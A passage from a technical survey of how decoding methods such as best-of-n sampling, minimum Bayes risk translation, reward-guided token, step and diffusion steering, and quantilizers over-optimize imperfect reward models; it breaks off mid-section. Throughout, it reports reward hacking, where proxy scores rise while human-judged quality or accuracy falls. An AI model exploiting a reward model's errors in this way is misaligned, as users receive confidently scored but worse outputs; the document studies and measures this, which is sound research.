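On GSM8K, a developer who kept sampling past the peak would have used more compute and lost nearly eight percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.2 points or less, so noise doesn't explain the drop. Two newer reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, also produced a rise and then a fall on GSM8K, and did worse than the older proxy.

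One of the high-scoring wrong answers was to a problem about the difference between two people's laundry. It had numbered steps and small equations, but it used half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and got 50 pounds instead of 100. It also left out the final line requested in the prompt. The reward model still placed it at the 99.8th percentile of the sampled answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model scores verbosity as if it were quality.

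The missing final line makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues remark that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, but not all of them follow the required format. If the grader counted those as wrong, part of the fall on GSM8K would reflect formatting rather than mathematics. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer a few fixed options, so guessing would score far above 1.7%, and most of the selected responses must have lacked an answer the grader could read. Long responses may also have reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing.

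The decline is still real, because a program that reads the final line needs it to be there, and the reward model was selecting against it. But a person reading the same responses might find the loss smaller than the table shows, at least on GSM8K.

### Translations that metrics overrate

Machine translation provides evidence with human judgment as the standard. Automatic metrics of translation quality have long existed, and the newer ones are neural networks trained on human ratings, much like reward models. Some of these metrics score a translation using only the source sentence. Picking the candidate with the best such score is best-of-n sampling, which translation researchers call reranking or quality-estimation decoding.

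Other metrics compare a translation with a reference written by a person, and no reference exists when the system is in use. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by comparing the candidates with one another. With $M(y_i, y_j)$ as the metric's score for candidate $y_i$ when $y_j$ serves as the reference, the method returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(y_i, y_j).$$

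If most candidates give Monday as a parcel's arrival day and one gives Tuesday, the Monday candidates raise one another's scores. The method therefore selects for consensus, as measured by the metric.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested both methods with 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model. They compared the selected translations with greedy decoding. These are some of the automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET are neural metrics, and chrF measures overlap with a human reference in short runs of characters:

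| How the translation was chosen | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Selecting with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, as expected. The XCOMET-XXL score also rose, although it was not used for selection, and many researchers would have taken that as independent confirmation.

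Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with one rater judging every version of a given passage. By these ratings, selection with a single neural metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX from Chinese to English and MetricX-QE from English to Malayalam, although other neural metrics had rated those translations as significantly better.

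In Chinese user reviews translated into English, selection with MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. In the translation MetricX selected, the seller says the item isn't in stock. This translation reads smoothly, and MetricX gave it a better score than the accurate greedy version. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates only with one another makes such errors more of a problem, because a fluent mistake shared by many candidates will look like agreement.

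This experiment doesn't trace a curve, so it can't show whether or where quality peaked. It also compares best-of-n with greedy decoding rather than with a single random sample, which is what best-of-n gives at n = 1. If random samples are worse than greedy ones, selection may have improved on them and still only matched greedy decoding. The ratings do establish that neural scores rose sharply without a general improvement for readers, and that checking with a second neural metric didn't reveal this lack of improvement. HPS v2 and ImageReward likewise rose together as the guidance scale increased.

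In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. As a baseline, they compared greedy English-to-Chinese translations of individual sentences from a 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model. For more than 70% of sentences, chrF and the neural metric COMET agreed on which translation was better.

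Pombal and colleagues then compared the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output with its output when COMET was used to select from 20 candidates. Agreement between COMET and chrF fell to about 63%, and in most of the remaining cases COMET went up while chrF went down. Where chrF stayed level, COMET still rose by almost 2 points. By an earlier rule of thumb for translation systems, a gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule doesn't apply when COMET was also used to select the translations.

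chrF also penalizes good translations that are worded differently from the reference, so disagreement with it doesn't prove that quality is worse. Human scores from a 2024 translation contest provide stronger evidence. For a system that selected translations with COMET, the COMET gains were inflated relative to the human scores when compared with GPT-4, which hadn't used COMET.

The same problem occurred when language models acted as judges. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average grade it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

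Pombal and colleagues also tested a less direct use of metrics, choosing the training data for a small translation model. Neural and word-overlap scores mostly improved together. Training this way distorted the scores less than selecting outputs at decoding time, which leaves the weights unchanged, but it is only one way of training on a metric, and a mild one.

### Where quality did not fall

If the score used to choose an output is always correct, as with error-free unit tests or known answers, increasing n can raise the chance of returning a right answer but never lower it.

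Regressional error doesn't cause a fall either when quality and noise are both normal, but it does waste some of the selection, and Yu and colleagues work out how much in a simplified case. If the true reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the proxy's error has standard deviation $\tau$, best-of-n achieves a fixed fraction of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

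With equal spreads this is 71% for every n, so their theory doesn't reproduce the declines in their experiments. Those declines must come from errors that get worse near the top of the ranking.

In translation, selection worked when it relied on several metrics. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Human raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in greedy ones, and one combination of metrics did best in five of the six language pairs. A bad translation must score well on many metrics to be selected this way, which is harder if the metrics' errors differ. But the test stopped at 128 candidates, and errors the metrics share could still dominate the selection with more.

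Kovacs and colleagues also cite several studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations selected with a single metric to greedy ones. They suspect that selection helped then because the frozen models often wrote clumsy sentences, so picking the most fluent candidate was a real improvement. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, which left less to gain, while the metrics still missed some accuracy errors. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that selection gained less with a larger frozen model, but the gap between proxy and gold scores barely shrank. If that holds generally, a developer who upgrades the frozen model should measure the best n again, and may find that the old reward model is no longer good enough to choose among the new model's answers.

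## Steering each generation step with a reward model

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to score answers only after the frozen model has finished them, so it wastes computation on completing answers that began badly. Other methods apply the reward during generation. They can reach high scores with less computation, but they have to estimate how an unfinished output will score, and optimization can exploit errors in those estimates as well as errors in the reward model.

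### The tilted distribution

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show that many steering methods approximate the same target. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a complete output $y$ under the frozen model, $r(y)$ its reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the steering, the tilted distribution is

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{\lambda r(y')}}.$$

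This distribution maximizes the average reward minus $1/\lambda$ points for each nat of KL divergence from the base distribution. At $\lambda = 2$, for instance, the penalty is half a point per nat.

A weak tilt toward the reward may change the model's output little. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral answer one point more. At $\lambda = 1$, the neutral answer still appears only 23% of the time. At $\lambda = 3$, it appears 69% of the time, so developers have a reason to increase $\lambda$.

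To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, a decoder would choose token $v$ after the text $y_{<t}$ with probability proportional to

$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\,e^{\lambda r(y)} \mid y_{<t}, v\,\right].$$

The expectation is an average over every way the frozen model might finish the answer after $v$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{450}$ continuations, so practical methods have to approximate the expectation.

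The choice of approximation affects how often each continuation is picked. Suppose an answer is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "It depends". Every "Yes" answer has a reward of 2, while 90% of "It depends" answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 4. At $\lambda = 1$, the expected exponentiated reward is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for "Yes" and $0.9 + 0.1\,e^4 \approx 6.4$ for "It depends", so the exact tilt picks "Yes" 54% of the time. A method that averages the rewards before exponentiating uses weights of 7.4 and $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, so it picks "Yes" 83% of the time.

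Sampling a few continuations doesn't solve the problem. With five "It depends" continuations, there is a 59% chance that all of them score 0, which makes the opening look far worse than it is. If one of them scores 4, the estimate is 11.7, nearly twice the correct value. A decoder that favors openings with high estimates will therefore favor those whose sampled continuations happened to score well, even if the reward model is perfect.

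### Steering text one token at a time

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a small reward model to predict the final reward from the text so far. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 2 million comments that people had labeled for toxicity, training it to predict the label from each prefix of a comment. At each step, the decoder takes the frozen language model's 20 or 50 most probable tokens, has the reward model score the text with each one added, and multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the predicted reward, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the steering strength. If one token's predicted reward is 0.02 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other token's is multiplied by 7.4 at $\beta = 100$ and by about 400 at $\beta = 300$.

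They steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text and measured toxicity with an outside classifier, the Perspective API. For each prompt they took the most toxic of 25 continuations. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 served as a rough measure of fluency, and diversity is the number of distinct word pairs relative to length. These are the results with 20 candidate tokens:

| Strength β | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
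| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.384 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 0.76 |

Toxicity kept falling as steering got stronger, so the decoder did more than exploit errors in its reward model. But the reward doesn't measure fluency, and each further reduction in toxicity came with a larger rise in perplexity. Moving from no steering to $\beta = 100$ cut toxicity by 0.236 and raised perplexity by 2.4. Increasing $\beta$ to 300 cut toxicity by only another 0.049 and raised perplexity by another 6.3. Someone who wants text that is both civil and readable would probably stop well before 300, though the best stopping point is unknown without human ratings.

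The same reward model worked less well on LLaMA, a newer family of models. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2, which distorts the scores of unfinished text. If so, a reward model can be accurate for one generator and inaccurate for another even when both produce the same words.

### Prefix scorers and blockwise selection

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023, put this approach on a firmer mathematical footing. They train a prefix scorer, a network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the average reward if the frozen model completes it. With $V$ for the scorer's prediction, the tokenwise version samples each token with probability proportional to

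$$p(v \mid y_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(y_{<t},\, v)}.$$

This exactly solves a problem that trades reward against KL divergence separately at every token, which differs from tilting whole answers. Because $V$ is an average reward, "It depends" would get only the 17% from the earlier example, even with a perfect scorer.

The blockwise version is a close relative of best-of-n. It samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the KL divergence is at most

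$$\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil.$$

With four candidates per block, a 128-token answer can diverge from the original model by up to 2.5 nats if the blocks have 32 tokens, and by up to 10.2 nats if they have 8. Choosing among four complete answers gives at most 0.64 nats. Shorter blocks therefore allow much stronger optimization with the same number of candidates per block.

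Mudgal and colleagues first used answer length as the reward, which is easy to measure without error. Blockwise selection with 6 candidates matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. They then trained a reward model on people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and used a larger language model to compare the steered answers with the frozen model's. Blockwise selection improved the answers substantially and tokenwise steering improved them little, but neither matched best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks generally did worse.

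The prefix scorers' errors may explain part of this. On pairs of complete answers, the reward model agreed with human preferences 70.9% of the time and the prefix scorers about 63%. The scorers were given the complete answers, so the gap came from imperfect learning rather than missing text. Mudgal and colleagues suggest that noisy training data is the likely cause.

They restricted their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because earlier work had found signs of overfitting beyond that point, so their curves give little evidence about stronger steering. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested stronger steering with ARGS, which also steers token by token. As the strength increased, the average reward kept rising while the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged a win or a tie fell below 40%. With GPT-4 standing in for the true reward, this is the pattern of reward hacking,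 and capping the reward prevented it.

### Searching over reasoning steps

For math problems, developers often steer generation one reasoning step at a time instead of token by token. A process reward model scores each step of an unfinished solution. Beam search keeps the few partial solutions with the highest scores and generates several possible next steps for each, and the reward model scores the new steps.

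Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze how such a search goes wrong. They write the score of a partial solution $\tau$ as

$$\hat V(\tau) = V(\tau) + b(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is its real value, $b$ a systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ random noise. A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. A search that keeps only one candidate fails at a step if any dead end outscores every viable candidate.

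With more dead ends, there is a greater chance that one gets a lucky score and beats a viable candidate. If one viable candidate's real value is 2 points above that of each dead end, and the scores have no bias and noise of standard deviation 1, the search makes the wrong choice 8% of the time against one dead end and 29% of the time against seven. This is the winner's curse again, but here it can occur at every step. If each step carries a 5% risk of dropping the last viable candidate, the search permanently loses 40% of ten-step solutions.

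Keeping more candidates at each step helps because the search then loses a promising continuation only if several scores are wrong at once. Scoring a dead end too highly is easier to recover from, but it wastes compute on continuations that can't succeed. *PRM-BAS* (2025), a study of reasoning about images and text, found that its process reward model had the highest training loss at the early steps, where it has little context. A search may therefore discard the right approach early, when its scores are least reliable.

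*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search did worse relative to repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently, as the number of samples grew. In one setting, search with a process reward model was over 20% ahead with one sample but had lost its lead by 16. In another, search guided by an outcome value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, fell behind at 4 samples and trailed by about 20% at 32. The disadvantage was larger on harder problems.

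This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it may seem, because the true reward didn't fall. Guided search kept improving with more samples, only more slowly than repeated sampling. A developer drawing many samples would still have done better without step-by-step steering.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested whether the score or the search was to blame. It ran the same beam search with two scores, the model's own perplexity and a process reward model, and widened the beam from one candidate to four:

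| Model | Change with perplexity (points) | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Within 0.1 | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | −5.4 | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | −3.9 | 42.3% | 51.2% |

A wider search helped all three models when the score was informative. The losses with perplexity fit the likelihood trap described earlier, but they are uncertain. Llama's standard error was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so its drop is only about one and a half standard errors. Four is also a small width, and the gains with the process reward model might not continue at larger ones.

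Joo and Klabjan indirectly measured the harm from trusting a process reward model's scores too much. They left the generator and the reward model unchanged but modified the search to also keep promising alternatives with lower scores. Results improved by 17% to 35% on average. The original search had evidently been discarding useful partial solutions that the same models could have completed.

### Adding a reward gradient to each denoising step

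Image generators allow a more direct form of steering, because a small change to an unfinished image can be in any direction. At each step, the diffusion network can turn the noisy image $z$ into an estimate $\hat x(z)$ of the finished picture. If the reward model is differentiable, the sampler can calculate how to change $z$ to raise the estimate's score. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, describe the standard update, which in simplified form is

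$$z_{\text{next}} = \text{denoise}(z) + \lambda\, \nabla_z\, r(\hat x(z)).$$

The first term is the ordinary denoising step, and the second pushes toward a higher reward. This update can push toward anything the reward model scores, whereas classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

The estimate $\hat x$ approximates the average of all the pictures the noisy image could still become. Suppose half of them have a dog on the left and half have it on the right. The average contains two faint dogs, and its score may be a poor guide to the score of either picture. Uehara and colleagues list scoring the average image, instead of averaging over the possible images, as the most straightforward approximation. Early in sampling, the reward model also has to score blurry images unlike those it was trained on.

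### Why the usual approximation overshoots

A sampler can avoid blurry averages by completing the image from its current state and scoring the result. If it generates several completions, called particles, it averages their exponentiated rewards. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove in *Are we really tilting?* that this method also steers too strongly toward high reward when there are few particles. Samplers usually use few because each one takes computation.

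With one particle, the sampler follows the gradient of that image's reward at full strength. Exact guidance pushes less in the early steps, because much of the final image is still undecided and later steps can also raise the reward. The one-particle method pushes at each step as if no later step could raise the reward, and these pushes add up.

Dandapanthula and Boffi work this out exactly for a normal distribution and the reward $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. Let $s = \lambda\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the base distribution. Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction $2s/(1+2s)$ of the way to $a$ and divides the variance by $1+2s$. The one-particle method multiplies the variance by $e^{-2s}$, and for $s$ above about 0.85 it moves the mean past $a$. With a base mean of 0, a variance of 0.5, a target of 2.5 and $\lambda = 3$, their formulas give:

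| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0 | 0.5 | −6.75 | 0 |
| Exact tilt | 1.88 | 0.125 | −0.52 | 3.8 |
| One particle | 3.07 | 0.025 | −0.35 | 10.5 |

The one-particle method scores only 0.17 points higher than the exact tilt, but it moves almost three times as far from the base distribution and removes 95% of the variance.

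Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking because the sampler sacrifices fidelity to the base distribution for reward. It doesn't meet the definition used for best-of-n, because the reward in this example has no errors and no better measure of quality falls. With a learned reward, however, the extra distance takes images further into regions where the reward model may be wrong. Their result explains why guided samplers move so far from the base distribution, but not which of the reward model's errors they exploit.

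Adding particles is an inefficient remedy. In the same setting, the effect of using $k$ particles instead of one grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ln k}$. Going from 8 particles to 64 therefore takes eight times as much compute but raises this limit by only 41%.

### The missing welder and reward damping

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested their account on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Given a prompt for a picture of a welder, ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder. It also produced flat blue images when the reward was for blue, and an artist and some candles disappeared.

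Brightness is clearly different from picture quality, so these cases mainly illustrate the mechanism. ImageReward is a more realistic test. One prompt asked for a split scene with a miner above and below ground and a family dinner fading on the opposite side. Guidance by ImageReward produced a single dramatic picture of a miner, without the split. In a dull market scene, guidance brightened the lamps but left the rest washed out, although the reward was for a vibrant market.

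Their remedy, reward damping, starts with a weak push and strengthens it as the image becomes settled. With $t$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), it replaces the fixed strength with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the variance still left in the final image at time $t$. In the example above, the strength is 0.75 at the start, 1 halfway through, 2.8 at $t = 0.9$ and 3 at the end. This recovers the exact tilt for a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Real images don't follow one, so developers have to tune the assumed variance of the base distribution, which adds another decoding setting.

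With damping, the welder stayed in the picture and the miner's scene kept its split. Generating an image took 7 to 15 seconds without guidance, 11 to 23 with one guided particle, and 37 to 76 with eight. Damping adds almost nothing to the one-particle time, so it takes about a third as long per image as using eight particles. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge it at least as good at preventing hacking. In most of their comparisons, the eight-particle runs used half the nominal strength, which should have made hacking less likely, so the choice of strength doesn't obviously favor damping. But they generated only four images per setting and compared them visually, so their results illustrate the effect without measuring how often hacking occurs.

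Dandapanthula and Boffi did publish scores for a different kind of failure. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from a vision-language model asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The average probability of "yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary one-particle guidance, 0.78 with eight particles and 0.83 with damping. They call this hacking too, but "failed optimization" is a better description, because ordinary guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise.

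Selecting the best of 16 images brought all four methods to between 0.90 and 0.91. A new starting point might make an unreadable sign readable where small changes to the image may not. A gradient also can't steer generation toward the better of two distinct kinds of image if the reward is constant within each kind. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, in a simple case where half of all samples are of the right kind, guidance leaves that share unchanged, while choosing the best of four samples raises it to 94%.

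### Checking images with other rewards

Jeon and Kim compared several guidance methods on 5,000 captions, using one reward to steer and others to check the result. Their own method, RadAG, changes the network's attention, which determines how much each region of the image draws on the others. It uses the reward gradient to choose changes that make the predicted image worse, then pushes the original prediction away from the worse one. Because it calculates the gradient through only the last part of the network, RadAG takes 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods they tested.

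The results differed most when the target was an aesthetic score, which depends on the image alone. FreeDoM, an earlier method that repeats gradient-guided steps, raised the aesthetic score on two versions of the FLUX.2-klein generator but lowered ImageReward, which also considers the prompt:

| Method | Aesthetic score, 4B | ImageReward, 4B | Aesthetic score, 9B | ImageReward, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
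| No guidance | 5.292 | 1.071 | 5.396 | 1.207 |
| FreeDoM | 6.149 | 1.026 | 6.085 | 1.149 |
| RadAG | 6.521 | 1.107 | 6.621 | 1.223 |

FreeDoM also improved two other measures of visual quality, so its images probably became more attractive by some standards while following their prompts less well. RadAG raised the aesthetic score further without lowering any of the other rewards. That is encouraging, but Jeon and Kim tested each method at only one tuned strength, so we can't tell whether stronger guidance would reverse the gains. They also used no human raters. When the target was PickScore, RadAG raised the scores from both ImageReward and HPS v2, which had already risen together as images became more saturated.

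Some exploits appear only in fine details that a broad description of the picture would miss. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), a noise-adjusting method similar to ReNO. As the number of steps spent optimizing PickScore rose to 30, DNO added unnatural patterns to fine textures, despite a penalty meant to keep the noise ordinary. *Spectral Evolution Search* attributes the patterns to reward models' excessive sensitivity to fine detail.

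*MIRA* penalized drift in the images instead of the noise, and people preferred its results in 80.3% of head-to-head comparisons with methods such as DNO. Both kinds of method leave the weights frozen, so the difference must come from how they use the reward. The study doesn't establish that people would have preferred the original images to DNO's.

### Whether this is still decoding

These methods optimize decoding, since they do not change the generator's weights. Calling them parameter tuning is misleading because the reward model influences every step of every output, even when a developer adjusts only $\lambda$, much as one adjusts temperature.

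The reward also passes far more information to the decoder than the roughly four bits needed to choose one of 20 temperatures. Best-of-16 passes up to 4 bits for each answer. A reward that picks among 20 candidate tokens at each of 20 steps can pass up to 86 bits for each answer, which is enough to favor particular phrases. These reward models also take all the words as input, which the unmasking controllers described earlier did not. In image generation there is no list of candidates, and the gradient can push a picture toward patterns that the frozen model would almost never produce.

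These methods don't always avoid training either. In most of the experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, the prefix scorer began as a copy of the small language model it steered, so they trained about as many weights as they froze. They also used the scorer with two other generators without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-n. This makes the scorer easy to reuse, but if it overrates certain phrases, it would also overrate them with the next generator.

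## How far decoding can amplify a rare bad output

One argument for the safety of frozen weights was that if the model almost never writes the text on which a reward model fails, a few samples should rarely contain any of it. Elementary probability guarantees this for best-of-n, but not for most other decoding methods.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

Let $B$ be any set of outputs that a developer wants to avoid, and let $p$ be the probability that a single draw from the frozen model lands in it. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can return an output from $B$ only if at least one draw landed there. All n draws miss $B$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore

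$$P(\text{returned output} \in B) \;\le\; 1 - (1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

The second step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The amplification, the factor by which decoding raises the probability of $B$, is therefore at most $n$.

The proof makes no assumption about the reward, so the bound holds even if an adversary designed the reward model. The bound also applies to any other rule for picking one of n independent draws, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

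If $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is 100, the chance of a bad output is at most 0.01%. A service that answers a million prompts should then expect at most 100 bad answers, compared with 1 if it doesn't select among outputs. If $p$ is 1%, the chance is at most $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The simpler bound $np$ is uninformative in this case because it equals 1, and no probability can exceed 1.

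No smaller bound would hold for every reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output $y$, assuming that no two outputs have the same score:

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores lower. For the highest-scoring output, $F = 1$ and $F^- = 1 - p$, so the formula gives exactly $1-(1-p)^n$. The worst case is therefore a reward model that scores bad outputs highest.

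To use the bound, a developer needs to know $p$, and measuring a small probability takes many samples. If $m$ samples contain no bad output, the developer can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about $3/m$. Keeping the limit at 1% with $n = 100$ requires $p$ to be below 0.01%. To establish that, the developer needs about 30,000 samples with no bad output and some way of recognizing a bad one.

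The average rate of bad answers across prompts can also be misleading. If 1% of prompts always produce a bad answer and the rest never do, selection doesn't change the rate. If every prompt instead has a 1% chance of a bad answer, the average before selection is the same, but best-of-100 could raise it to 63%.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule, the quantilizer, with the same kind of guarantee. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution. In decoding, the base distribution is the frozen model's output distribution, and the proxy reward ranks the outputs.

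A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each output in the top fraction by $1/q$ and never returns the others. For any hidden cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q}\, c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of sampling from the frozen model. Best-of-100 has the same limit because it also can't make any output more than 100 times as likely.

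The two methods differ below the very top of the ranking. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring outputs by nearly 100, but it multiplies the probability of outputs at the 99th percentile by only 37. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output in the top 1% by 100, so its average output ranks slightly higher, at percentile 99.5 instead of 99.0. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates Taylor's general result that, for a given limit on amplification, no rule achieves a higher expected score than quantilization.

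A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs and returning one of the 10 best at random. The chance of returning a bad one is at most $1000p/10$, or $100p$. Best-of-100 has the same upper bound with a tenth of the samples.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't offer this protection. Suppose the frozen model produces an output one time in a million, and a decoder returns it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the frozen model. The decoder has amplified that output 10,000 times, yet its divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-100 has a divergence of up to 3.6 nats but can't amplify any output more than 100 times. A small divergence keeps most outputs about as likely as before, but a rare one can still become much more likely.

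The guarantee limits expected harm only relative to the base distribution. If the frozen model often writes harmful text, 100 times its expected harm may be intolerable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a similar problem arises when a decoder selects more than once per answer.

### Selecting at every step

When blockwise selection chooses among $K$ candidates per block, each choice can multiply a continuation's probability by up to $K$, so an answer of $m$ blocks can become up to $K^m$ times as likely. With 4 candidates for each of 16 blocks, the limit is about 4.3 billion times. Best-of-4 on complete answers generates about as much text but can make an answer at most 4 times as likely.

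Suppose a bad answer consists of 16 blocks, and the frozen model writes each one 42% of the time given the blocks before it. A single draw produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. If decoding instead samples four candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest reward, and the bad continuation always scores highest, each bad block appears with probability $1 - 0.58^4$, or 89%, and the whole answer with probability 15%. Best-of-4 sampling over whole answers would return it at most about four times in a million.

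Beirami and colleagues describe stepwise selection as in effect scoring an exponentially large number of complete answers, which is also why it saves computation. The KL bound given earlier grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but each equal increase in nats can multiply a particular answer's probability by the same factor.

However, a weaker form of the simple bound still holds when the harm comes from a single step. If an agent takes 50 actions, choosing each from $n$ candidates that each have probability $p$ of being harmful, its chance of taking a harmful action is at most $50np$. The much larger factor applies to harm that depends on a whole series of choices.

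### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding needs only one pass through the model, but it can amplify a single sequence far more than best-of-n. Suppose the likeliest token has probability 0.6 at each of 100 steps. Ordinary sampling produces this particular sequence with probability $0.6^{100}$, while greedy decoding always produces it. The amplification is

$$\frac{1}{0.6^{100}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

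A milder setting also has a large effect. If one other token has the remaining 0.4 probability at each step, a temperature of 0.5 raises the more likely token's probability from 0.60 to 0.69. This multiplies the probability by 1.15 for each token and by about 1.6 million for the sequence.

These figures describe one exact string, but users care about how often outputs have some bad property. If 1% of ordinary samples have it, no decoder can make it more than 100 times as common, since the share can't exceed 100%. Lowering the temperature shifts sampling toward steps the frozen model already makes more probable, whatever their reward, so a bad output becomes more common only where those steps lead to it.

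Modern chat models seldom repeat themselves, but reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, can still get stuck in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smallest of three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses at low temperature, and the largest in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

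Pipis and colleagues explain how a small model can get stuck in a loop when its teacher doesn't. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. A student that hasn't learned which of five possible steps is right spreads the 70% evenly over them, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, becomes the most likely single choice. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time, while sampling still moves forward most of the time, though often in the wrong direction. Raising the temperature can get the student out of the loop, but it doesn't teach the right step, and in the experiments the smaller models still wrote longer solutions than the teacher.

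A thorough search exposed a similar flaw in older translation models. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) introduced an algorithm guaranteed to find the output with the highest model score, and that output was often an empty translation. Ordinary beam search missed the highest-scoring output for more than half of the sentences, so it often avoided returning an empty translation.

### Reward steering

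Steering with a reward model can concentrate probability just as strongly, and the reward determines where it goes. Under the tilted distribution, the amplification of an output $y$ is

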